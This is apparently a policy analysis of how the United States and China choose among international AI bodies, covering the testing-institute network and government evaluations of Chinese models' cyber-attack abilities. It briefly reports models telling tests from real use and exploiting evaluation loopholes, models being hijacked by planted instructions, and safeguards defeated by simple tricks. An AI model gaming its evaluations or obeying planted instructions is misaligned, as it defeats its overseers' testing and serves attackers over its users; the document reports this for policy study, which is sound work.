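# How the United States and China choose between international AI bodies, and what it does to cooperation on frontier risk

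## The venues, who belongs to them, and what forum shopping means

Governments deal with advanced artificial intelligence in more than a dozen international bodies. Some are older organisations that have added AI to their work, including the United Nations, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, whose members are mostly rich market economies) and the committees that write technical standards. Others were created in the last few years, including a network of government institutes that test AI models, a UN panel of scientists, an American partnership on chip supply chains and a cooperation organisation founded by China. No treaty or custom ranks these bodies. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based, both belong to some of them, while only one of the two belongs to others. Since 2025 their governments have disagreed openly about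 which bodies should matter.

### Frontier risk and the need for other governments

The disagreement matters most for frontier risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable AI models, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or a system that its operators can no longer control. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, covers these dangers under "emerging risks", along with fraud and effects on jobs.

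A government can do much about frontier risk by itself. It can test the models that companies build on its territory, fund research, and pass laws. But there are four tasks it cannot do alone.

One task for cooperation on frontier risk is sharing evidence. Because models improve fast and evidence about their dangers arrives slowly, governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits may leave people exposed. Pooling what each country has seen should shorten the wait. Countries can also help each other with testing, which has become harder. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers can miss a dangerous capability. An institute that finds a way around this can share its method with the others. Countries also need to warn each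 other when an AI system takes part in an attack across borders, because the country that notices is not always the one that can stop it. The hardest task is agreeing on limits, such as a capability level above which no developer may release a model without particular safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025, but most such measures remain voluntary, and a government that turns one into law for its own companies alone may handicap them against foreign rivals.

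Some of these tasks depend more than others on both powers taking part. Testing methods can be shared through published papers. A warning requires a known contact on the other side who will believe it. A limit on what developers may build or release achieves little unless the United States and China both keep to it. A split between venues could therefore rule out a common limit while barely affecting the exchange of methods.

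### Who belongs where

Here, a venue is any body, network, summit or standing dialogue in which governments deal with AI. In the table, "excluded" means the body's design gives a government no way to take part, and "out" means the government is absent for any other reason.

| Venue | Date | Members | Function in AI | Binding force | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | November 2023 | Invited governments, organisations and companies | Joint declarations | None | In | In |
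| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the network") | November 2024, under an earlier name | Government AI testing institutes | Common methods for testing models | None | In | Out |
| ISO and IEC | 1947 and 1906 | National standards bodies | Technical standards | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires a standard | In | In |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | 1865 | Nearly all states, with companies as sector members | Technical standards, as a UN agency | As for ISO and IEC | In | In |
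| OECD | 1961 | 38 countries | AI principles, policy data | None | In | Out |
| G7 | 1975 | Seven countries and the EU | Code of conduct for AI developers | Voluntary | In | Excluded |
| G20 | 1999 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Leaders' and ministers' statements | None | In, host in 2026 | In |
| APEC | 1989 | 21 Pacific Rim economies | Leaders' and ministers' statements | None | In | In, host in 2026 |
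| UN Scientific Panel | August 2025 | 40 individual experts | Assessment of the evidence | None | No government seats; rejects UN governance of AI | No government seats; supports the panel |
| UN Global Dialogue | August 2025; first held July 2026 | Open to all 193 UN members | Discussion among governments | None | Entitled to a seat; rejects UN governance of AI | In |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Proposed July 2025 | States that join | Cooperation on AI development and governance | None on non-members | Out | In, founder |
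| Pax Silica | December 2025 | The United States and partner countries | Supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals | None | In, founder | Excluded |
| Super Intelligence Dialogue (the American name) | Agreed September 2026 | The United States and China | Talks on AI, including incidents | None | In | In |

No body in the table can compel the United States, China, or any of their AI companies to do anything about a frontier model. The closest any of them comes is setting a technical standard that a legislature later writes into law.

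Political scientists call such a set of bodies a regime complex. The standard account, Alter and Meunier's *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (2007), defines the condition as the presence of "nested, partially overlapping and parallel international regimes that are not hierarchically ordered". Within a country, a court or a cabinet can settle which of two agencies has the last word, but nobody can do this between countries. Alter and Meunier argue that governments resolve the overlaps through negotiation when they want the same thing. When they want different things, they block these efforts, and each picks the rule or interpretation it likes best.

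### Forum shopping and three things like it

Forum shopping is choosing, among bodies with overlapping remits, the one most likely to give the result a government wants. For example, in a dispute over sweeteners, Mexico and the United States each wanted a hearing where its own complaint would count. Mexico requested a panel under NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, over access for its sugar to the American market, and then taxed imported American soft drinks. The United States challenged the tax at the World Trade Organization (WTO) instead. Mexico objected that the tax was part of a larger sugar dispute that belonged under NAFTA. The WTO's panel and its Appellate Body ruled for the United States on the tax, while Mexico's own claim remained undecided.

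Busch (2007) argues in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* that governments choosing where to file a trade dispute consider the precedent a ruling would set as well as their chance of winning. A forum's membership determines how widely that precedent applies. Some governments want a precedent that covers a few regional partners, some want one that covers all their trade, and some would rather not file at all because they fear others will use the precedent against them. AI bodies don't issue rulings, so the parallel is loose, but membership still affects how far an agreed text reaches. A text that a government agrees with a dozen allies shapes the conduct of close partners, while a UN text reaches 193 states, any of which may later cite it against the government that sponsored it.

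Three other strategies are easily confused with forum shopping. In regime shifting, a term from the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, a coalition moves an issue from one body to another to change the rules themselves. A forum shopper, as Alter and Meunier define the term, wants a favourable decision under the existing rules. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) describes the classic case of regime shifting, which concerns patents. In the 1980s rich countries wanted stricter patent protection but could not get it in the World Intellectual Property Organization, where every country has one vote and developing countries were pressing for looser standards. They moved the subject to the world trade talks, where they could make market access depend on it, and secured a binding agreement on intellectual property in 1994. Developing countries later used the same strategy to loosen the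 rules, seeking statements on public health from bodies such as the World Health Organization and then using these to bargain for exceptions at the WTO.

Morse and Keohane call the founding of a rival body "competitive regime creation". It is one of two forms of what they call "contested multilateralism"; the other is "regime shifting". Contested multilateralism has three conditions: an institution already exists, with a mission and settled practices; a dissatisfied coalition moves its activity to a different institution, old or new; and the second institution's practices conflict with the first's or significantly modify them. A new organisation that only adds to what exists would fail the third condition, so being founded later does not by itself make it a rival. Talks between two governments also fall outside the concept, because it requires at least three states.

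A government can also refuse every venue. Busch counts not filing as one of a forum shopper's options, which makes sense for a trade complaint because a government can simply drop the matter. For AI, it is more useful to treat refusal separately from forum shopping, because a government that shuns one body but works hard in another wants some international result, unlike a government that stays away from them all.

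These strategies should be kept distinct because they do different damage. A government that shops between forums leaves the neglected body standing and can return to it, while a government that founds a rival competes with the older body for members and attention. Morse and Keohane might find the distinction unnecessary, since they regard forum shopping and regime complexity as aspects of "the same generic phenomenon", and they are right that one government may use several of these strategies within a few years.

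Researchers have not settled whether the damage exceeds the benefit. Alter and Meunier found that across trade, refugees, human rights and election monitoring, overlap sometimes strengthened cooperation and sometimes brought waste and pointless competition. A later theoretical paper, *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling*, argues that contestation lowers the gains from cooperation in the short run, and that a coalition's willingness to accept this loss shows its complaint is serious. The two institutions may then accommodate each other. This requires both sides to still want a bargain, and the accommodation comes, if at all, in the long run. Both conditions are a poor fit for a technology that changes from month to month.

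### Two doctrines in one week

Both governments published their preferences in the last full week of July 2025. The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July. Its passage on international bodies, headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", lists the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the ITU and ICANN, which manages internet names and addresses. The plan says the United States supports like-minded nations working together on AI in line with shared values. It objects that too many of these bodies' efforts have called for burdensome regulation, or for vague codes of conduct with a cultural agenda at odds with American values, or have been influenced by Chinese companies that want to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

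The heading does not fit every body on the list. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7, so Chinese influence can hardly be the main complaint about them, and the charge that fits them is regulation. Just Security, a journal of law and security policy, read the passage as alleging Chinese interference in the codes of conduct, but the wording ties Chinese companies only to the surveillance standards. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, a comparison of the two plans, describes Washington as promoting its approach through OECD principles and the G7. That was a fair description of American practice, but the passage puts both bodies under the same suspicion as the UN.

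The passage also contains no order to leave. Its only recommendation is that the State and Commerce departments use the American position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to argue for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. Tech Policy Press' *The US aims to win the AI race* noted that the Trump White House had voiced no support for the UN or multilateral bodies generally but evidently saw why the ITU mattered. The plan is more decided on export controls, where it calls for "plurilateral" arrangements, meaning agreements among a chosen group of countries, to avoid relying solely on multilateral treaty bodies.

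*America's AI Action Plan* addresses frontier risk a few pages later. It accepts that the most powerful systems may pose new dangers in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it assigns their evaluation to CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, working with the developers. Because America leads, the plan treats the risks in American models as a preview of what adversaries will soon possess. It provides for evaluating foreign models from outside, but not for comparing results with the countries that built them. Biosecurity is the exception to this self-reliance. The plan wants companies that synthesise DNA to screen their orders and customers, and it calls work with "allies and partners" on international adoption essential.

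China followed on 26 July with the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The plan has thirteen points and names no rival country. According to the American standards institute ANSI, in *China announces action plan for global AI governance* (2025), it offers practical steps to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. That initiative favoured talks within the UN framework on a new international institution for AI and opposed exclusive groupings. Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* reported that Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation (later WAICO) at the same conference.

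The plan's best-known line, in its eleventh point, takes the UN as "the main channel" for helping developing countries close the digital divide and for building a digital governance system that respects sovereignty and differences in development. The same point calls on governments to support the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, and mentions safety there alongside fairness and inclusion. The tenth point, on safety itself, calls for risk assessment, a testing and evaluation system, shared information on threats, and emergency response, but assigns none of this to the UN or any other body. The plan assigns standards to the ITU, ISO and IEC. Its most concrete offer on testing, platforms on which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments, is listed as help for developing countries. Chinese doctrine is therefore much clearer about where governments should discuss development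 and sovereignty than about where they should handle a dangerous model.

China had already built support at the UN for its approach to AI. In 2024, the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution that tied AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026). China and Zambia co-chair the Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, which submitted the resolution and which Carnegie counts at eighty countries and UN entities. China kept the same emphasis in a further cooperation plan of 17 July 2026, issued by the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments. The plan covers eight areas, and the account of it in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) begins with data, computing power and open-source development.

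Washington distrusts nearly every general body and trusts selected partners, while Beijing favours the body with the widest membership, where its support among developing countries counts for most. Both want to keep their seats in the bodies that set technical standards, and neither country's doctrine proposes a forum where the two would discuss frontier risk with each other.

### The summits that both attended

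The AI summits did include both governments from the start, though participants attended more consistently than they agreed. The United Kingdom held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and others followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

| Summit | Text | Governments behind it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
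| Bletchley, day two | Statement on safety testing | 10 countries and the EU, with AI companies | Yes | No |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 89 countries, with international organisations | Yes | Yes |

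The two rows for Bletchley cover different groups of governments. The UK government (2023) announced that on the first day the United States and China joined in a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. On the second day, a smaller group took up model testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments in that group, all of them allies or close partners of the United States, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but does not list China. The pattern of including China in general statements but not in testing already existed a year before Donald Trump's re-election, so the doctrine of July 2025 cannot have caused it.

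The United States and China both signed again at New Delhi, but the declaration required little of either. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called it nonbinding, and the Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found only voluntary initiatives in it, with no concrete commitments. The Daily Sabah counted 86 countries and two organisations as supporters. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala signed later, bringing the total to 91, according to the Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The preamble, in the copy on the site of the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), begins with sharing AI's benefits among all humanity, whereas the common ground at Bletchley had been AI's dangers.

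The summits' most durable product on frontier risk is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, and his colleagues state that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the 2026 edition. The published list has 29 countries, including China, the United Kingdom, India, France and Japan, but not the United States. The first edition, published in January 2025, carried the name of the US Department of Commerce. Bengio confirmed that the US government commented on drafts of the second edition and then declined to back it. Its reasons remain unclear.

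Such backing should not be overstated. Panel members gave technical feedback, but the independent writers kept full control of the text, and a disclaimer states that the report need not represent the views of any government. Even so, it is significant that in February 2026 the United States withheld its backing from a scientific review of frontier risk but endorsed a declaration without commitments.

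### Three questions for each case

Lists of signatories and members leave much unexplained about the seven cases of venue choice between 2024 and the end of 2026. Three questions help explain each case.

A government can shop between bodies only if it has a way into at least two of them, so we need to distinguish governments that chose their place from those that others shut out. We can't infer China's preferences from its absence from the G7, because the seven members never offered it a seat. The United States, however, chose not to sign in Paris.

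A venue deals with frontier risk if governments use it to address dangerous capabilities or loss of control, through evidence, testing, warnings or limits. A body can have AI in its title and spend its sessions on skills, investment or access to computing power instead. Those are legitimate subjects, but a dispute over where to discuss them may not harm frontier safety.

Another question is whether anything useful passed between the United States and China, meaning something that a tester, a developer or a ministry could act on. This could be a result, a method, a warning, a contact who answers, or a limit that both sides keep. Signing the same declaration is not enough by itself. Information that passes indirectly also counts, for example when Chinese and American experts work on the same scientific review although one of their governments does not take part.

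## The safety institute network, founded without China

China was not among the governments that discussed model testing on the second day at Bletchley. Over the next year, the United States and its partners turned that work into a standing network of government AI testing institutes. The network deals more directly with frontier risk than most venues do, because its members compare ways of measuring what the most capable models can do.

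### From Seoul to San Francisco

The British and American governments launched the first two AI safety institutes around the Bletchley summit of November 2023. Technical staff at these government offices tested advanced models and tried to improve the tests. In the Bletchley Declaration, China and the other signatories promised to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy, traces what became of that promise.

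At the Seoul summit in May 2024, a smaller set of governments issued the Seoul Statement and committed to a global network of institutes. China sent representatives to the summit but did not join the commitment. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers made there. Zhipu is now called Z.ai outside China, and its models later became some of the main subjects of American and British testing.

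The US Commerce Department hosted the founding meeting in San Francisco that November. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Chinese experts joined some of the meetings as individuals, but China was not a member.

It remains unclear why China had no institute. DigiChina collected three explanations that observers offered in private. Chinese ministries may have moved slowly because they had no precedent for such an institute. The organisers may have wanted a club of like-minded partners. Or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. All three explanations could be true, but only the first would make China mainly responsible for the absence.

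The network was set up to connect national institutes, and China did not have one at the time. DigiChina concluded that this was at least part of what kept China out. China's absence in 2024 is therefore weak evidence of what Beijing wanted, and not enough to count as forum shopping.

### CnAISDA and the Chinese testers behind it

The October 2024 survey *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found several government-linked Chinese bodies doing the same kind of work as the British and American institutes. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry, had carried out third-party AI evaluations since 2018. Its Fangsheng platform checks a model's output for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". A few of its tests come closer to loss of control, such as one that apparently checks whether a model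 appeals for rights. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research centre, had published SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that includes requests for help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

A foreign institute that wanted to discuss testing with China thus had several possible partners but no obvious choice. Shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, China put forward the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. Its website described it as representing China in dialogue with AI security research institutions around the world, and the list of summit side events called it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute".

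CnAISDA is a consortium of eight existing institutions. They include CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Peking University and Tsinghua University, which acts as the main contact. When DigiChina examined CnAISDA, the association had not announced a director, and it was unclear whether it would have a secretariat. There was also no clear sign that it was a formal government office, although some of its members sit under ministries and the state supervises them all.

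This makes CnAISDA a different kind of partner from a government testing institute. The American institute had its own agreements on research and testing with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, so it could promise a foreign partner work on unreleased models. DigiChina found nothing to suggest that CnAISDA could do the same with DeepSeek or Zhipu. Its members could share their own research and methods, but it is much less certain whether any of them could pass on a confidential result on China's behalf.

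Vocabulary is also a difficulty, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. CAICT published a framework for AI security in 2018, before the present field of AI safety took shape. The association's name also pairs safety with development, in keeping with Xi Jinping's habit of treating the two as goals to balance. An agreement to cooperate on *anquan* could cover loss of control, network security or political control over what a model writes, and the two sides might realize only later that they meant different things.

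DigiChina interpreted the new association, CnAISDA, as a bid for inclusion. It also expected opposition to Chinese participation to persist, because DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models had just heightened the sense of competition. Whether or not CnAISDA asked to join the network, it was not a member in mid-2026, when the membership was still the original ten.

### The network drops "safety"

In 2025 the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which remained in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The British institute also replaced "safety" in its name with "security". The network dropped the word in December 2025, when its members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

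Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, saw a draft document that called the change a "re-focus". The official announcement, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, uses the same word and names the United Kingdom as coordinator. It emphasizes trust, adoption, jobs and the science of measurement, and has no passage on severe harm. The new wording fits the Trump administration's preferences well, although the announcement does not attribute it to any one member.

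It is reasonable to see the renaming as cosmetic, because a government that wants to know whether a model can help build a weapon needs good measurement, whatever the body that develops it is called. But measurement doesn't settle how much of a dangerous capability is too much, and a network would find that harder to agree on than how to test for it.

The network remained active in 2026. Early in the year it published a list of key practices and open questions in evaluation, which NIST carried among its own news. It then met in Seoul, on the margins of another research conference, together with companies and civil society groups. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the meeting coincided with the completion of the network's first guidance document, which is meant for independent evaluators. The guidance covers four matters:

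- how to define what an evaluation is for and choose benchmarks to match
- how to keep results comparable, for instance by using the same settings and scoring rules
- how to draw out a model's best performance, since a lazy test can miss a real capability
- how to keep logs and find faults in the test itself

The American contribution is clearest in the guidance, which builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American publication on evaluation practice. CAISI also has a wider programme of standards work. At the Seoul meeting, UK AISI presented a new engineering handbook for evaluations, and the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes published papers on open questions. UK AISI's account lists the United States as a member but does not credit it with any paper or tool of its own there. The United States has stayed in the network and supplied some of its technical foundations, but other governments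 appear to do more of the organising.

Much of this output is public, so a tester in Shanghai can use it as easily as one in Ottawa. The Canadian paper argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about how they test, but should withhold data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, cyber datasets, and details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. These materials bear most directly on frontier risk. Network members can exchange them privately if they trust one another enough, but China, as a non-member, cannot count on receiving them.

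### A joint test of a Chinese model

The institutes had also begun running joint tests before the Paris summit. DigiChina described China's part in both the tests and the meetings as uncertain. In July 2026, a joint test examined a Chinese model without any Chinese institute taking part.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model privately. On 23 July, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

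The first part used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser, and asks it to turn each flaw into a working attack. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target machine. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model in this field, scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

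For the second part, the institutes used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which the testers estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it could break into a small, badly defended network by itself once someone had given it initial access and told it to attack. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it was easier than a well-run real network.

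Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The two institutes called their findings preliminary because the way the model was hosted allowed only a selection of tests, and its overall cyber score rested on ExploitBench alone. They had also switched off the outer safeguards of the American models to measure their full capabilities, so a member of the public using those models would have got less help.

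### Testing Chinese models from outside

CAISI had been publishing evaluations of Chinese models since 30 September 2025, two months after *America's AI Action Plan* called for them. The first compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI reported that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, the Chinese models were far easier to hijack, meaning that an attacker could get them to follow planted instructions instead of the user's. They also repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

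The report's presentation was openly political. It called Chinese models "adversary AI" (South China Morning Post, *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*, 2025), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that relying on them was "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, 2025). Some of the subjects CAISI evaluated also had little to do with severe harm. A later CAISI evaluation found Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, highly censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Buyers and politicians may care about censorship, but it does not affect whether the model can help build a weapon.

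In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* was sceptical. CAISI's chart showed a widening gap, while an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis showed a steady one, and the outlet suspected the agency of a political agenda. Part of the difference may come from CAISI's use of private tests, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than its developer's report implied. Private tests are harder to game because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen, but the results are also harder for outsiders to check.

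The clearest view of CAISI's methods comes from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The testers downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. They checked their set-up by reproducing two scores that Z.ai had published, then ran nine benchmarks. GLM-5.2 almost matched the American models in mathematics. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, it scored 41.7 against 80.1 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and on ExploitBench it scored 21.4 against 57.2.

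The safeguard results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten exploit-building tasks presented without the malicious framing. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. However, none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it, a marked improvement on DeepSeek's results the year before. The agency included that finding in its summary, which suggests that it was not trying only to discredit Chinese models.

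UK AISI published its own comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in the same month. The testers gave each model 70 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, from those suited to a technically minded novice to those needing an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task and ten runs through "The Last Ones". For each open-weight model, the testers then looked for the closed American model that had performed about as well and counted the months between the two release dates.

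| Tester | Chinese model | Subject | Comparable American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, as The Decoder reported | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
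| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

The two institutes agree closely on GLM-5.2's cyber skills, although they used different tests. It is less clear how far DeepSeek V4 Pro is behind the frontier. In the simulated attack, it did worse than even Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was itself behind the frontier, so UK AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months seems to understate the model's lag on that test. UK AISIregards its network simulations as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer simulations.

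The direction of change may matter more than the exact figure. In UK AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. A full run at the simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At such low prices, an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

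Estimates from outside government are similar. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports estimates of about 4.4 months from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and four months from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so its interest is opposed to the US government's. Chinese state media prefer a different measure. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Both kinds of figure can be right, because three points on a general index may hide a wide gap in a difficult skill such as building exploits.

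UK AISI treated the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a similar model. It warned that its results did not predict how soon open models would match the sudden jump in cyber skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August, gave a partial answer. On 17 September, CAISI published an assessment that called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could, and that simple tricks defeated its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor that sells closed models, so their comparison with Claude's safeguards deserves some caution. CAISI's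 separate finding makes their claim about capability easier to believe.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, the third network member to test GLM-5.3, published its evaluation on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code.

### What only the developer can supply

These tests call into question how much China's absence from the network matters. If the American, British and Japanese institutes can download a Chinese model and test it themselves, they may not need Chinese cooperation.

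With the weights, CAISI could run GLM-5.2 as often as it liked, on its own machines, without Z.ai's permission. A tester can also study how easily someone can remove the safeguards, which is the right thing to study in an open-weight model because any attacker can do the same. In this respect Chinese open-weight models are more transparent to foreign governments than the closed American models are to the public.

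But the tests come late. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 appeared 22 days after the model did. As UK AISI points out, a developer who has published weights can no longer withdraw the model, monitor its use or add safeguards that every copy will keep. Later test results can help defenders but cannot change the release. Anthropic, by contrast, kept Mythos Preview closed and gave selected defenders access first. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

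Earlier testing might have helped while Z.ai was delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights. When it announced the model, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Even in two weeks, a foreign institute with a working relationship with Z.ai could have run its hardest tests and sent back the results. The early assessment of Kimi K3 shows that institutes can do some of this testing without an invitation if the developer offers a hosted version first, though the hosting restricted which tests they could run.

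A model's weights do not include its training data or the developer's internal test results and plans for the next model. Only a developer that hosts a model can see how people try to misuse it on its service. Z.ai published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyber capability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI had no claims to check on those subjects. CAISI also chose not to use Z.ai's online service, so its report does not describe any additional protections that customers of that service may have.

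CAISI has a much closer relationship with American companies. For the GLM-5.2 comparison, it ran versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that the public cannot obtain, with the system-level safeguards turned off. NIST also lists CAISI agreements with OpenMined, a non-profit, for joint research, and with the General Services Administration for testing AI that federal agencies may buy. A Chinese developer has little reason to offer similar access to an American agency that calls its models "adversary AI".

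### The distillation dispute

The American government also accuses Chinese developers of copying competitors' models by distilling them without permission. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, and companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models.

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models, and called the activity aggressive, malicious and targeted (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). In November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks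 and fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on this harvesting.

Some Chinese commentators dispute the motive behind American warnings about Chinese AI. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in a report that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. The preface to a Chinese translation of the report, in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), dismissed the alleged threats as material for lobbying Washington to suppress China and told readers not to take the report as objective fact. This is a magazine's view, not the government's, but it suggests how a Chinese audience may receive a CAISI evaluation, however careful the testing.

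It is harder to establish how much harvesting explains than whether it took place. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised the possibility that distillation accounted for the model's weak showing on cyber tasks. The idea has some logic, because the public versions of American models have safeguards against dangerous cyber requests, so anyone copying their answers would learn less about cyber tasks than about mathematics or ordinary programming. If this were the full explanation, Chinese models should have stayed well behind in the most dangerous skills, but GLM-5.3, released a few weeks later, did not fit that pattern.

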